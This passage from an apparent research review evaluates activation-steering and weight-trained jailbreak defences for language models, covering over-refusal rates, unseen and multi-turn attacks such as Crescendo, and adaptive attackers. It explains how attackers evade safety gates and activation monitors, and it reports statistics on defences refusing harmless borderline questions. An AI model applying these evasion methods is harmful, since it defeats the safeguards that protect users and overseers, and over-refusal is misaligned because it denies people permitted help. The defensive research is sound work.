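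That push also lets more attacks succeed. When the researchers removed it on Gemma, the model withstood 92.1% of attacks instead of 85.9%, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 48.3% to 33.1%. The trade-off was better on Qwen, where the push reduced protection by about one point and raised the share of safe questions answered from 79.6% to 91.1%.

These figures can't be compared directly with AlphaSteer's, even though the two papers have three authors in common and both use GPT-4o as the judge, because results differ widely even on undefended models. AIM prompts failed on undefended Qwen 25% of the time in Sheng and colleagues' test and 92% of the time in Zhao and colleagues'. For GCG the figures were 22% and 88%. CAST on Llama stopped 67% of Cipher prompts in one paper and none in the other. The prompts or the set-ups must differ a great deal, although the attacks have the same names.

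The same problem affects *TERM* (2026), which describes a newer defence and compares it with AlphaSteer on six attacks. On Qwen, TERM stopped 98.3% of attempts and AlphaSteer 98.8%, while TERM refused 1.2% of safe XSTest questions and AlphaSteer 4.4%. The AlphaSteer figures are identical to those Sheng and colleagues published, so they probably don't come from a new run on the same prompts. On Gemma, the reported over-refusal rates are 5.2% for TERM and 20.8% for AlphaSteer, but in Sheng and colleagues' test, Gemma failed to fully answer 18.0% of the safe questions even without a defence.

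### Defences trained into the weights

Two of the main alternatives to steering also work on activations, but by retraining the model, so no intervention is needed at inference time.

Circuit breakers are meant to break off a harmful answer from the inside. The usual version, which *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) calls representation rerouting, compares the activation $h$ of the model in training with the activation $h_0$ that the original model has on the same text. Leaving out the weights on the two terms, the training minimises

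$$\underbrace{\max\big(0, \cos(h, h_0)\big)}_{\text{on harmful text}} + \underbrace{\lVert h - h_0 \rVert}_{\text{on harmless text}}$$

Suppose the original activation on a harmful text is (0, 4). An activation of (3, 4) still has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with it, so training pushes the activation further, towards something like (3, 0), where the similarity is zero. The model then lacks what it needs to continue the harmful answer and often produces nonsense. On harmless text, the second term keeps the activations where they were.

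Latent adversarial training searches for small changes to the activations that would make the model comply with a harmful request, then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite those changes. *Steering Beyond the Support* uses a similar loop to learn its steering field, but trains a small separate network instead of the model.

Chen and colleagues compared both methods with AlphaSteer and their own field. They also included ROSI, which permanently writes a single safety vector into the weights and so works much like steering without a gate. They ran six attacks on harmful requests from HarmBench and reported average StrongReject scores rather than success rates. To measure over-refusal, they asked borderline questions from OR-Bench and used GPT-4 to classify which answers were refusals. Each table cell lists results for Llama-3-8B, a 7B Mistral model and Qwen2.5-7B, in that order.

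| Defence | Average StrongReject score (%) | Harmless OR-Bench questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 / 59.7 / 33.3 | 7.4 / 1.7 / 4.6 |
| Circuit breakers | 3.9 / 5.4 / 5.7 | 49.0 / 83.3 / 35.5 |
| Latent adversarial training | 5.1 / 6.7 / 5.8 | 38.4 / 32.3 / 28.3 |
| ROSI | 6.0 / 8.5 / 7.8 | 31.4 / 35.7 / 31.8 |
| AlphaSteer | 5.4 / 5.9 / 4.5 | 24.4 / 25.6 / 25.5 |
| Learned field | 4.0 / 5.3 / 4.5 | 16.6 / 20.7 / 23.3 |

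All five defences protect about equally well. Their averages on any one model differ by at most about three points, and on Llama there was little to stop, since AutoDAN scored only 3.0% with no defence. They differ much more in over-refusal. Circuit breakers had the lowest average score on Llama, but refused twice as many harmless questions as AlphaSteer, and on Mistral they refused five out of six.

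AlphaSteer's Mistral figures are a best case because the researchers fitted that version on all six kinds of attack. AlphaSteer did considerably worse on kinds of attack left out of the fitting. The learned field also had an advantage in the last column, because 500 of its training prompts were OR-Bench questions.

This damage would have barely shown up on ordinary ability tests. Chen and colleagues ran three, covering science questions, common misconceptions and grade-school maths (GSM8K), and no defence lost more than six points on any of them. Mistral with circuit breakers refused 83.3% of the borderline questions but still solved 42.8% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 43.0% without the defence.

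In Sheng and colleagues' test, circuit breakers stopped fewer attacks than AlphaSteer and left the models worse at maths. They stopped 84.4% of attacks on Llama, 86.6% on Qwen and 70.1% on Gemma. The share of GSM8K problems solved fell from 81% to 48% on Llama and from 96% to 17% on Qwen. Chen and colleagues' version of the same Qwen model, also with circuit breakers, solved 84.8%. A gap that large must come from how each group trained the defence, so defences called "circuit breakers" can perform very differently.

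Circuit breakers don't always protect small models either. *BarrierSteer* (2026) reports that on Qwen2-1.5B, circuit breakers halved the success rate of plain harmful requests, from 17.5% to 8.8%, but that AutoDAN succeeded more often with them (42.9%) than with no defence (27.5%). Simply adding a steering vector reduced AutoDAN's rate to 7.5%.

Ordinary refusal training also changes the weights. Sheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to refuse, using as much data as they used for AlphaSteer. The fine-tuned model withstood 68.6% of attacks, fewer than with AlphaSteer. It resisted AutoDAN and GCG much more often than before, but barely improved against PAIR and did slightly worse against ReNeLLM. Its AlpacaEval win rate also dropped to 31.4%.

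Steering therefore compares well with these defences in the tests that include both, although researchers who develop a steering method ran all of those tests. Estimates of how much over-refusal circuit breakers cause also differ widely. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the original circuit-breaker paper reports over-refusal of no more than 6.2%, while *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports 16.5% for Llama-3-8B and 27.0% for Mistral. *Beyond Surface Alignment* also found that Llama refused less with circuit breakers than with latent adversarial training, whereas Chen and colleagues found the opposite.

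### Why the harmless questions matter so much

AlphaSteer's results vary in the same way. With AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5-7B, the only model in both main comparisons, failed to fully answer 4.4% of the safe XSTest questions, up from 2.8%, and refused 25.5% of the OR-Bench questions, up from 4.6%. Each group fitted its own version of AlphaSteer, but the difference in questions probably explains much of the gap.

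XSTest mostly checks whether a model refuses safe prompts because they contain alarming words. OR-Bench's borderline questions resemble harmful requests in subject as well as wording, so a gate that ignores stray vocabulary can pass XSTest and still do poorly on OR-Bench. AlphaSteer also has no threshold, so it can apply some steering to a borderline question that only partly resembles a harmful one.

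*PatchBench* can test this explanation because it separates similarity in wording from similarity in structure. It uses 50 prompts per model, each of which had produced a harmful answer. For each prompt, another language model wrote 19 harmful variants (such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings) and 10 harmless neighbours. Five of the neighbours keep the structure of the original request but give it a harmless purpose, and the other five reuse its alarming words in a harmless question. A classifier then decided whether each answer was a refusal. Each table cell gives the results with no defence, with AlphaSteer and with AdaSteer, in that order.

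| Model | Harmful prompts refused (%) | Harmless neighbours answered (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 92.5 / 87.9 | 98.6 / 94.2 / 84.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 73.2 / 77.2 | 99.2 / 95.8 / 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 87.7 / 88.5 | 97.1 / 73.8 / 65.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 65.8 / 87.6 | 98.8 / 94.8 / 86.7 |

On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer refused 26% of the harmless neighbours, although the same model had answered just three fewer of the 250 XSTest questions with AlphaSteer than without it. It refused mainly neighbours that shared the structure of a harmful request, and much less often those that shared only its words. AlphaSteer on Llama had evidently learned to ignore alarming words, which is what XSTest tests, but not the structure of a harmful request.

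On three of the four models, AlphaSteer answered about 95% of the harmless neighbours, so losing one in four isn't a fixed property of the method. It also stopped fewer harmful prompts on Mistral and Gemma than on Llama, which suggests that it answered more neighbours there partly because its steering was weaker. AdaSteer showed a different pattern, with substantial losses on Llama from shared words. On every model, both methods answered far more harmless neighbours than unconditional steering, which answered between 28.4% and 66.8%.

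The two side effects aren't always large on the same models, either. AlphaSteer lowered MMLU scores by 10.3 points on Mistral and 10.2 on Gemma, the models where it had little effect on neighbouring prompts, but by only 2.5 points on Llama.

A defence fitted to spare certain harmless prompts will look best on similar ones. The benign data for AlphaSteer included 10,000 prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and 900 problems from the training half of MATH. Two of the four tests of performance on harmless prompts, AlpacaEval and MATH500, closely resemble this data. Sheng and colleagues checked how much this mattered by refitting AlphaSteer without any mathematics. On GSM8K, Llama still solved 84% of the problems, while Gemma went from 79% to 78% and Qwen from 95% to 91%. So the benign data doesn't have to include a subject, as long as it covers most of the activation space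 that the subject uses. When the researchers cut the benign data to 3,000 prompts, XSTest and AlpacaEval accounted for about three quarters of the total drop in scores, and the mathematics scores fell less.

A gate can also seem to have no side effects because it never fires on the harmless prompts tested. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports such a result for two models that don't rely on attention alone. The detector fired on every jailbroken harmful prompt and on none of 100 harmless prompts chosen to sound risky, so over-refusal stayed at its unsteered rate, 32% on one model and 3% on the other. A detector that wrongly fires on 3% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of firing on none of the 100.

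High over-refusal on OR-Bench needs the same caution as low over-refusal on XSTest, because people disagree about which OR-Bench questions are harmless. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which nearly half of them could count as harmful under other criteria. AlphaSteer's 25% refusal rate may therefore include some refusals that a stricter operator would want. But the undefended models refused only 1.7% to 7.4% of the questions, so this can't explain the whole increase unless those models were answering many questions they should have refused.

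How much a 25% refusal rate on borderline requests would matter depends on who uses the model. Suppose steering raises that rate from 5% to 25%. If 2% of the requests to a general chat service are borderline, steering adds unwarranted refusals for 0.4% of all requests. If the service is for security analysts or toxicologists and half of its requests are borderline, the figure is 10%.

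## Does protection extend to kinds of attack the defence was not fitted on?

Protection extends partly to kinds of attack the defence was not fitted on. AlphaSteer cuts the harm from these jailbreaks by about half, compared with about nine tenths for the kinds in its fitting data. A defence trained on simulated jailbreaks and one built on a sparse autoencoder generalise better. Attacks spread over several messages are a larger problem, and they still succeeded about nine times in ten in a direct test of steering towards refusal.

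### AlphaSteer on unseen attacks

Chen and colleagues fitted AlphaSteer to a 7B Mistral model four times, with more kinds of jailbreak in the fitting data each time, and ran the same six attacks against every version. The two attacks not yet described are GPTFuzz, which mutates existing jailbreak templates, and FewShot, which builds prompts from examples. The table gives average StrongReject scores in percent, with bold for attacks that were in the fitting data.

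| Fitted on | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | FewShot | Average, unseen attacks | Average, all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3 | 74.7 | 51.3 | 62.9 | 65.5 | 40.6 | – | 59.7 |
| GCG | **8.8** | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 | 32.3 | 28.4 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | **8.1** | **1.9** | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 | 29.2 | 21.2 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | **8.4** | **1.5** | **4.2** | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 | 29.6 | 17.2 |
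| All six | **8.2** | **1.8** | **3.4** | **7.8** | **7.2** | **6.8** | – | 5.9 |

Fitting on GCG alone lowered the average for the other five attacks from 59.0% to 32.3%, so some protection carries over. Adding AutoDAN and then GPTFuzz lowered the average for PAIR, TAP and FewShot only slightly, from 32.8% to 30.8% and then to 29.6%. It fell to 7.2% only when the fitting data included those three attacks.

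AlphaSteer's push is $\lambda(w \cdot h)\,r$, where $w$ scores how harmful an activation looks and $r$ is the refusal direction. Adding new attacks to the fitting data changes $w$ but not $r$. The last row shows that pushing along $r$ can stop PAIR, so the most likely explanation for the earlier rows is that the gate scores PAIR prompts as less harmful than they are, which makes the push too weak.

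The experiment covers one model and adds the attacks in one order, so it can't show, for example, whether fitting on PAIR would have been enough to stop TAP, a closely related attack.

*Constitutional adapters* reports the same problem. Its first steering vectors, trained on the contrast between blocked harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, were abandoned because they generalised poorly to other jailbreaks. More elaborate steering methods, including AlphaSteer, gave no consistent improvement over the plain refusal direction.

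The steering direction was computed without any jailbreaks. Adding it at every token of Qwen3.5-4B cut the average success rate of four ready-made attacks from 34.9% to 10.9%. Steering that is applied to every prompt doesn't depend on detecting an attack, so an unfamiliar attack can't prevent it from being applied, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

### Reading an average

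The last column of the table has a lesson for other papers. The average over all six attacks fell from 28.4% to 17.2% as the fitting data grew from one kind of attack to three, while the average for unseen attacks fell by less than three points. If a share $q$ of the test prompts comes from kinds of attack in the fitting data, the reported average is

$$\bar{s} = q\, s_{\text{seen}} + (1-q)\, s_{\text{unseen}}$$

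If a defence scores 5% on seen attacks and 30% on unseen ones, its average score is 5% when all the test attacks were in the fitting data, 17.5% when half were, and 30% when none were. An operator who expects new attacks needs the score on unseen attacks, $s_{\text{unseen}}$, which a single average doesn't reveal.

Half of the malicious prompts that Sheng and colleagues fitted AlphaSteer on came from a jailbreak collection. In their headline results, it stopped 92% to 98% of attacks on average, but these figures show how well it would stop new kinds of attack only to the extent that the collection differs from the seven attacks in the test.

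In *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* (2026), the defence is by design fitted and tested on the same seven attack families. The method builds one steering direction for each family on Qwen3-8B, and the test uses 100 prompts from each. SafeSteer, one of the comparison methods, receives the correct family label for every prompt, which an operator would not have.

Papers also use "unseen" to describe the subject of a harmful request. *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra* has a separate test on seven unseen categories of harm, and *BarrierSteer* reports results on harmful behaviours held out of training. These tests measure whether a defence works on new subjects, not whether it works against new kinds of attack.

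### Training on simulated jailbreaks

Chen and colleagues address this with a learned field trained on simulated jailbreaks, which they make by adding a vector $Rv$ to the activations of refused requests. None of the six attacks is therefore used to fit the defence. On Mistral, it kept their success rates between 1.4% and 7.1%, slightly better on average than AlphaSteer fitted on all six. No attack exceeded 7.1% on Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-7B either.

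Chen and colleagues choose the size $R$ by its effect at a later layer. While $R$ is small, the shift there is nearly equal to $RJv$, where $J$ is a matrix of slopes. They raise $R$ until the actual shift $\Delta h$ departs from this prediction by a chosen ratio:

$$\rho = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_v\left[\frac{\lVert \Delta h(Rv) - RJv \rVert^2}{\lVert RJv \rVert^2}\right]}$$

They aim for a $\rho$ between 0.5 and 0.75. If the predicted shift were (0, 4) and the actual shift (2, 2), their difference would have a length of about 2.8, so $\rho$ would be about 0.71.

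To check whether the simulated activations resemble real ones, they define a measure called subspace coverage. For each kind of attack $a$, they take real jailbreak activations, find the ten directions along which these vary most, and put the directions into the columns of a matrix $B_a$. The coverage of one simulated activation $h$ is the share of its squared length that lies in those directions:

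$$\text{Cov}_a(h) = \frac{\lVert P_a h \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}, \qquad P_a = B_a B_a^\top$$

If activations had only two dimensions and the real jailbreaks varied only along the second, a simulated activation at (3, 4) would have a coverage of 16/25, or 0.64, and one at (0, 4) would have a coverage of 1. The coverage for the whole attack is the average over the 20 simulated activations with the highest coverage.

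On Llama-3-8B, coverage rose for all six attacks during training while the average StrongReject score fell. Two changes to the training made both measures worse. When every simulated activation had to make the model begin its response with a fixed agreeing phrase, coverage improved for only a few kinds of attack and soon levelled off. When training no longer searched for activations that were hard to steer, coverage stayed low and the defence improved slowly.

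Chen and colleagues say that coverage is an aid to interpretation and not a causal proof, but in their conclusion they call it a decisive driver of performance. The evidence fits their caveat better, because each change to the training altered more than coverage, and on Llama there was little harm to remove in the first place. The measure can also overstate coverage, since twenty identical activations along just one of the ten directions would score a perfect 1. And because it needs real examples of an attack, operators can't use it to check how well the training covers an attack that nobody has collected yet.

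The test also leaves out the likeliest weak spot, encoded requests, since none of the six attacks uses a cipher or an encoding.

### CC-Delta on unseen attacks

Assogba and colleagues designed their experiment to test CC-Delta on unseen attacks. They applied 12 jailbreaks to 808 harmful requests and kept half of the requests for testing. CC-Delta's vector came from five templates: AIM, a "confidant" persona, two versions of a "developer mode" prompt, and a request for a Wikipedia article. They held out a sixth template, which presents the request as the last entry in a list of examples, because its structure differed most from the others.

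The held-out set also includes six attacks that rewrite the request. CC-Delta can't learn from these because it needs the original wording to appear inside the jailbreak. One splits sensitive words into fragments. The other five are persuasive rewrites that use different kinds of argument, so the seven held-out attacks are less varied than their number suggests.

The main comparison is with dense steering, which adds an average shift from jailbroken to plain requests at the same layer, without an autoencoder. On the unseen attacks, CC-Delta had a better trade-off between safety and usefulness on all four models. The gap was widest on Llama-3.1-8B, where dense steering ruined the model's ordinary performance. On the five templates used for training, dense steering did better on Gemma-2-9B, so testing that model only on those templates would have favoured the method that did worse on unseen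 attacks.

The size of the protection is less impressive. The next table shows safety across all 12 attacks, calculated as 100 minus the average StrongReject score. For each steering method, it uses the safest setting that lowered general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency by no more than 10 points each. The last column is for a simple alternative, a few sentences placed before the prompt to remind the model to behave responsibly.

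| Model | No defence | Dense steering | CC-Delta | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 | 60.4 | 63.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 70.1 | 70.5 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 67.4 | 74.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 | 57.3 | 70.4 | 64.1 |

CC-Delta added between 6.5 and 17.1 points. On Llama, the reminder added more, with almost no damage. With no limit on the damage, CC-Delta reached about 99 on every model, but its fluency score fell from around 100 to 20 or less. CC-Delta therefore generalises better than dense steering, but its protection is modest to begin with.

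Assogba and colleagues tested the parts of their method on Llama, the model where dense steering had done worst. Averaging features over the whole prompt, instead of only the request's tokens, caused large losses in general knowledge. Using only the request's tokens but replacing the statistical tests with a ranking of features by the size of their shift also made the trade-off much worse. With both parts removed, the model became safe mainly because it was no longer useful. The other three models might depend less on these parts.

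The selected features may explain why the defence transfers to other attacks. On Llama, the jailbreak templates weakened all of the top 25 features and silenced 19 completely. If rewriting attacks suppress many of the same features, a vector that restores them would help against both kinds of attack. The features' meanings give this explanation little support. The highest-ranked feature responds to text about free speech and assembly, which seems relevant, but another seems to concern musicians.

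### Attacks spread over several messages

All of these attacks fit into one message, but Crescendo, a well-known attack, uses several. The attacker opens with a harmless question and then refers back to the model's own answers, moving closer to the goal with each message. If the model refuses, the attacker withdraws that message and tries another. The attack needs only black-box access, and no single message has to look harmful.

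Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) found in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* that automated Crescendo attacks succeeded 54.2% of the time against Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. In the original tests of circuit breakers, unseen single-message attacks succeeded 3.8% of the time on average. The two tests used different requests and judges, and the automated judge sometimes disagreed with the researchers, but these problems are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

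They then examined five successful conversations by hand, keeping the wording of the final harmful answer fixed and varying how many of the preceding exchanges the model could see. A classifier trained on single-message examples labelled each token of that answer as harmful or benign. The share of tokens labelled harmful fell as the visible history grew, usually with a sharp drop once the model could see one earlier exchange.

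A gate trained on single messages, such as AlphaSteer's, could fail the same way, although gates usually read the prompt and this experiment measured the answer.

*Constitutional adapters* tests steering directly on Qwen3.5-4B, using two attacks: Crescendo and ActorAttack, which approaches the goal through people and things connected to it. Another language model wrote the messages and adapted them to the replies, using about 20 to 27 queries per request. A reply counted as a success if its StrongReject score was above 0.5.

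Besides the refusal direction, they tried a steer whose strength depends on the activation at each token:

$$s(h) = \alpha \max(0,\; w \cdot h + b)\, v$$

The steer was trained on about 18,000 synthetic documents that show an AI model following a written set of principles, with no jailbreaks or harmful requests. A control steer was trained on similar documents without the moral content to capture the side effects of such training, and its effect on the model's activations was subtracted from that of the first steer. The table gives attack success rates in percent. For the trained steers, these are averages over three training runs.

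| Defence | Four ready-made attacks | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9 | 99.2 | 95.0 |
| Safety instructions in the system prompt | 13.0 | 96.0 | 90.1 |
| Refusal direction | 10.9 | 90.9 | 88.1 |
| Control steer alone | 56.9 | 98.8 | 87.9 |
| Principles steer minus control | 11.5 | 83.9 | 51.0 |

Steering with the refusal direction reduced successful ready-made attacks by about two thirds, but reduced successful attacks spread over several messages by only 8%. The control steer, which was unrelated to safety, did as well against ActorAttack, a multi-message attack, even though it made the model easier to jailbreak with ready-made attacks. Some of the refusal direction's small gain against ActorAttack could therefore come from disrupting the model in general.

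The principles steer did much better against ActorAttack and increased over-refusal about as much as the refusal direction did. Its vectors were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, so it wasn't simply a stronger version of the same intervention. But Crescendo still succeeded 84% of the time, with rates ranging from 71% to 96% depending on the training run. Effects on three other small models were generally weaker and more variable.

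The main difficulty is more likely the gradual escalation of a conversation than its length. The same researchers placed up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses before a ready-made jailbreak. Safety instructions at the start of the prompt lost their effect, and eventually the model did worse with them than without. The refusal direction, which acts at every token, kept working.

Other types of defence are also vulnerable. *MT-JailBench* (2026) reports that a Crescendo variant succeeded at least 79% of the time on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o behind three different defences, including a guardrail designed for conversations of several messages.

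AlphaSteer, AdaSteer, CAST, CC-Delta and the learned field appear to have no published results against Crescendo or ActorAttack. Their results on single messages don't show whether they would withstand these multi-turn attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that pasting a whole Crescendo conversation into a single user message had almost the same effect on the activations as the original conversation and generally still worked as a jailbreak. As an easy first test, researchers could replay such transcripts against any steered model.

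*MASCing* (2026) describes a harder test, designed for a defence that steers which parts of a model process each token. The attacker runs Crescendo for up to 10 rounds, can rephrase a refused message up to 10 times, and gets five attempts at each of 100 requests. The attacker also knows that a fixed steering mask is in place and changes approach when the mask seems to have triggered.

### Monitoring whole conversations

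A gate could also use the history of a conversation instead of judging each message afresh. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, built a monitor of this kind for four models with 24 to 70 billion parameters. After each user message, it records the last token's activation $v_t$ at one middle layer and computes five numbers about how the activation has moved. One of them is the total distance travelled so far:

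$$C_t = \sum_{i=2}^{t} \lVert v_i - v_{i-1} \rVert$$

If the activation moves from (1, 0) to (1, 2) and then to (4, 2), it travels a distance of 2 + 3 = 5. An attacker who builds trust, shifts the subject and then escalates tends to produce a longer path than an ordinary user. A set of decision trees combines the five numbers with the activation and flags the conversation if any message scores above a threshold.

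Kulkarni trained the monitor on 2,625 conversations: synthetic ones, real ones from a public chatbot site (LMSYS), and attacks from the SafeDialBench benchmark. The table gives ranges across the four models.

| Training data | Tested on | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sources | All three sources | 85–89% | 2–4% |
| All three sources | Real conversations | 52–58% | 5–7% |
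| All except real conversations | Real conversations | 100% | 100% |
| All except SafeDialBench | SafeDialBench | 0% | None in this source |
| All except synthetic | Synthetic | 18–55% | 12–48% |

The monitor has a more extreme form of AlphaSteer's weakness. It works on the kinds of conversation in its training data and can fail completely on others. When that data included no real conversations, it flagged every harmless real conversation. Even when trained on all three sources, it caught only 31% to 42% of attacks in real conversations with more than 20 user messages, compared with 53% to 58% in those with ten or fewer.

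Even with a false-positive rate of 2.4%, the lowest of the four models, most of the monitor's alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 conversations, the monitor would catch about 89 of the 100 attacks and flag about 2,400 harmless conversations, so more than 96% of its alarms would be false.

Kulkarni suggests steering the model's next reply when the monitor fires, but tested only the detection. One version of the proposal would push the activation towards the average of benign conversations. That may be the wrong target for Crescendo, since Bullwinkel and colleagues found its harmful answers already lay closer to benign text than to harmful text. This is compatible with Kulkarni's detection results, because an activation can move far during a conversation and still end up among benign ones. Steering towards refusal seems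 a more natural response, although the refusal direction on its own did little to stop Crescendo.

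## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence?

Steering defences let more harm through when the attacker searches for new prompts against the defended model instead of reusing old ones. In a white-box test on Mistral, this kind of search doubled the harm that got past a learned steering field, to about a quarter of the undefended level. CC-Delta did worse against PAIR, because the settings that kept the model useful failed to prevent most of the harm. The best results against a persistent black-box attacker come from a defence that retrains the model instead of steering it.

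### Attackers who see only replies

Assogba and colleagues ran PAIR, an attack that uses only the target's replies, against CC-Delta on four models, allowing up to 20 queries per request. CC-Delta adds the same vector to every prompt, so it has no gate for the attacker to evade.

The table gives safety, again calculated as 100 minus the average StrongReject score. Each column shows the safest setting that keeps the loss in general knowledge, instruction-following and fluency each within a given number of points. Cells list CC-Delta first and dense steering second.

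| Model | No defence | Loss up to 10 | Loss up to 25 | Loss up to 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 22.0 | 29.6 / 24.4 | 67.5 / 48.4 | 92.9 / 93.9 | 98.8 / 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.4 | 25.2 / 21.8 | 34.1 / 22.4 | 77.2 / 39.3 | 98.7 / 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3 | 32.0 / 18.3 | 66.7 / 18.3 | 88.8 / 40.2 | 99.8 / 98.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.3 | 36.4 / 21.1 | 62.9 / 27.5 | 89.4 / 62.3 | 98.9 / 99.2 |

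PAIR is a much harder test than the 12 ready-made jailbreaks, against which the undefended models had safety scores of 53 to 68. With losses capped at 10 points, CC-Delta added 5.8 to 19.1 points of safety against PAIR, about as many as against the ready-made jailbreaks. But PAIR drew far more harm from the undefended models, so CC-Delta cut the average StrongReject score by only 7% to 23%, compared with 20% to 37% for the ready-made jailbreaks.

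Stronger steering made the models safer but less useful. With usefulness losses of up to 25 points allowed, three of the models reached a safety score of 63 to 68, while Gemma-2-9B reached only 34. On Llama, that setting lowered the average of the three usefulness measures from 84.5 to 71.4. With no limit on the losses, all four models scored about 99 for safety, but their average usefulness fell to between 29 and 42.

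CC-Delta still beat dense steering in most of the table, with the largest margins at intermediate levels of permitted loss. On Llama, dense steering gained only one point until the permitted loss exceeded 25.

A separate content filter protected the models better than light steering did. Assogba and colleagues also tested OpenAI's moderation service, which classifies text without changing the model. Safety against PAIR rose to 36–39 when the service filtered prompts and to 36–43 when it filtered replies. On every model, both scores were higher than CC-Delta's with losses capped at 10 points. The comparison somewhat favours the filter, because the researchers gave it the undefended model's usefulness scores and so ignored any harmless text it might block. They see filters and steering as complementary, which seems sensible, but they didn't test the two together.

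The PAIR test was also fairly weak, with 20 queries, less than a quarter of PAIR's default of 90. Assogba and colleagues also don't say whether they ran a new PAIR search for each steering setting. If they searched only against the undefended models, the test was static, and searching against the steered models could produce more successful jailbreaks.

### Searching for a suffix against a gated defence

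*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* describes a gated defence for Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that has no attention and instead carries information forward in a state it updates at every token. A linear probe scores the prompt once, and the defence adds a refusal direction at several layers throughout the reply only if the score passes a threshold.

The researchers attacked this model with suffixes found by a gradient-free search. The suffixes succeeded 97.5% of the time without the defence and 6.5% with it. The main experiments used 200 harmful requests per condition. If this experiment did too, 6.5% means 13 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 11%. A gradient-free search still needs a score to compare suffixes, so this attacker is closer to gray-box than to black-box.

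The probe accounts for nearly all of this result. A simpler defence that returns a fixed refusal whenever the same probe fires did equally well against attacks, so steering added no protection of its own. The two defences also had almost the same side effects. On a hard set of borderline OR-Bench questions, the undefended model refused 32.5%, the steered model 46.3% and the model with the fixed refusal 47.5%.

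The researchers also built a version of CAST with the same probe but a different steering direction, computed from the activations that accumulate from layer to layer instead of from the output of a single component before the model adds it in. This version had an attack success rate of 100% on each of three fixed attacks, including one that dictates how the answer should start. However, only about one in ten of its replies to harmful requests were coherent, and the judge, Llama Guard, had counted broken text as harmful. The result shows that this direction wrecked the model's output at the strength used, not that attackers got useful answers. It also doesn't show how CAST would do against the searched suffixes.

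### Why the gate is a target

The researchers then let the attacker optimise suffixes using gradients through the defended Falcon-Mamba. The probe fired on all 100 attacked prompts, and 1% of the attacks succeeded. But this kind of suffix worked only 15% of the time on the undefended model, so the defence had little to stop. The drop from 97.5% to 6.5% is better evidence that the defence works, even though that attacker had less access.

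The same kind of attack did better on a transformer, where optimising suffixes against the probe and the steering together raised the success rate from 3.7% to 15.3%. Suffixes optimised against always-on steering failed completely, and the researchers conclude that the attacker could exploit only the probe.

Attackers have evaded activation monitors by optimising inputs against them. A gate that decides whether to steer is also an activation monitor, and when it misses a request, the model answers as if it had no defence, however strong the steering would have been. A black-box attacker can't read the gate's score but can see whether the model refused, which is enough for a search such as PAIR to keep wordings that the gate misses.

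Sometimes the attacker doesn't need to search for a new attack. On RWKV-6, a recurrent model, a probe flagged every plain harmful request but none of the same requests when they were placed in the DAN template.

Removing the gate would remove this weakness, but the model would then refuse far more harmless prompts. Falcon-Mamba refused 12% of alarming-sounding harmless prompts both without a defence and with the gated one, but 86% with the same steering always on. Lowering the gate's threshold is a compromise, but it would add false positives, and the probe already fired wrongly on 21% of the borderline OR-Bench questions.

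AlphaSteer and AdaSteer, which use no threshold, have a milder form of the problem. CC-Delta avoids it because its vector never changes, but the PAIR results show that constant steering achieves little when it has to be weak enough for harmless prompts.

### What full access adds

An attacker who has the weights and the defence can optimise directly through the steering. Chen and colleagues tested this on their learned steering field, using GCG suffixes on Mistral-7B.

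| Setting | Average StrongReject score |
|---|---|
| No defence | 63.3% |
| Steering, suffixes not adapted to it | 7.1% |
| Steering, suffixes optimised through it | 12.6% |
| Steering, attacker also exploits the steering rule | 15.5% |

An adaptive attacker caused more than twice the harm that the static result showed, but the field still removed about three quarters of the harm in the hardest setting. Both adaptive attacks need gradients from the steered model, so for black-box and gray-box attackers the last row is an estimate of the most harm such suffixes could cause.

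The adaptive test result doesn't set a firm upper limit on harm from other attacks. Chen and colleagues tested one kind of attack on one model, and they report neither the number of requests nor the length of the search. The search also made less progress, by its own measure, on the steered model than on the undefended one. This could be because few suffixes work against the field or because the search had trouble finding them. The second explanation is plausible because the defence takes 20 steps through a neural network, which may make its gradients hard to follow. An attack that works on wording instead of gradients wouldn't have that difficulty. Running PAIR live against the same field with a large budget would help distinguish the two explanations.

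### An attacker trained by reinforcement learning

In *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026) built a more persistent attacker that still sees only the model's replies. They used it against five reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Their defence changes the model's weights, but it works on activations and its effect resembles that of steering.

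Activation consistency training uses pairs of prompts, a plain harmful request and a rewritten version that jailbreaks the model. The two usually have no wording in common at the end except about six tokens of the chat template, just before the model starts to think. Training makes the activations at those tokens the same for both prompts. If $T$ is the set of shared tokens, $h$ an activation of the model in training and $h_0$ one from the original model, the training minimises

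$$\sum_{l}\sum_{t \in T} \big\lVert h_t^{(l)}(\text{rewritten}) - h_{0,t}^{(l)}(\text{plain}) \big\rVert^2$$

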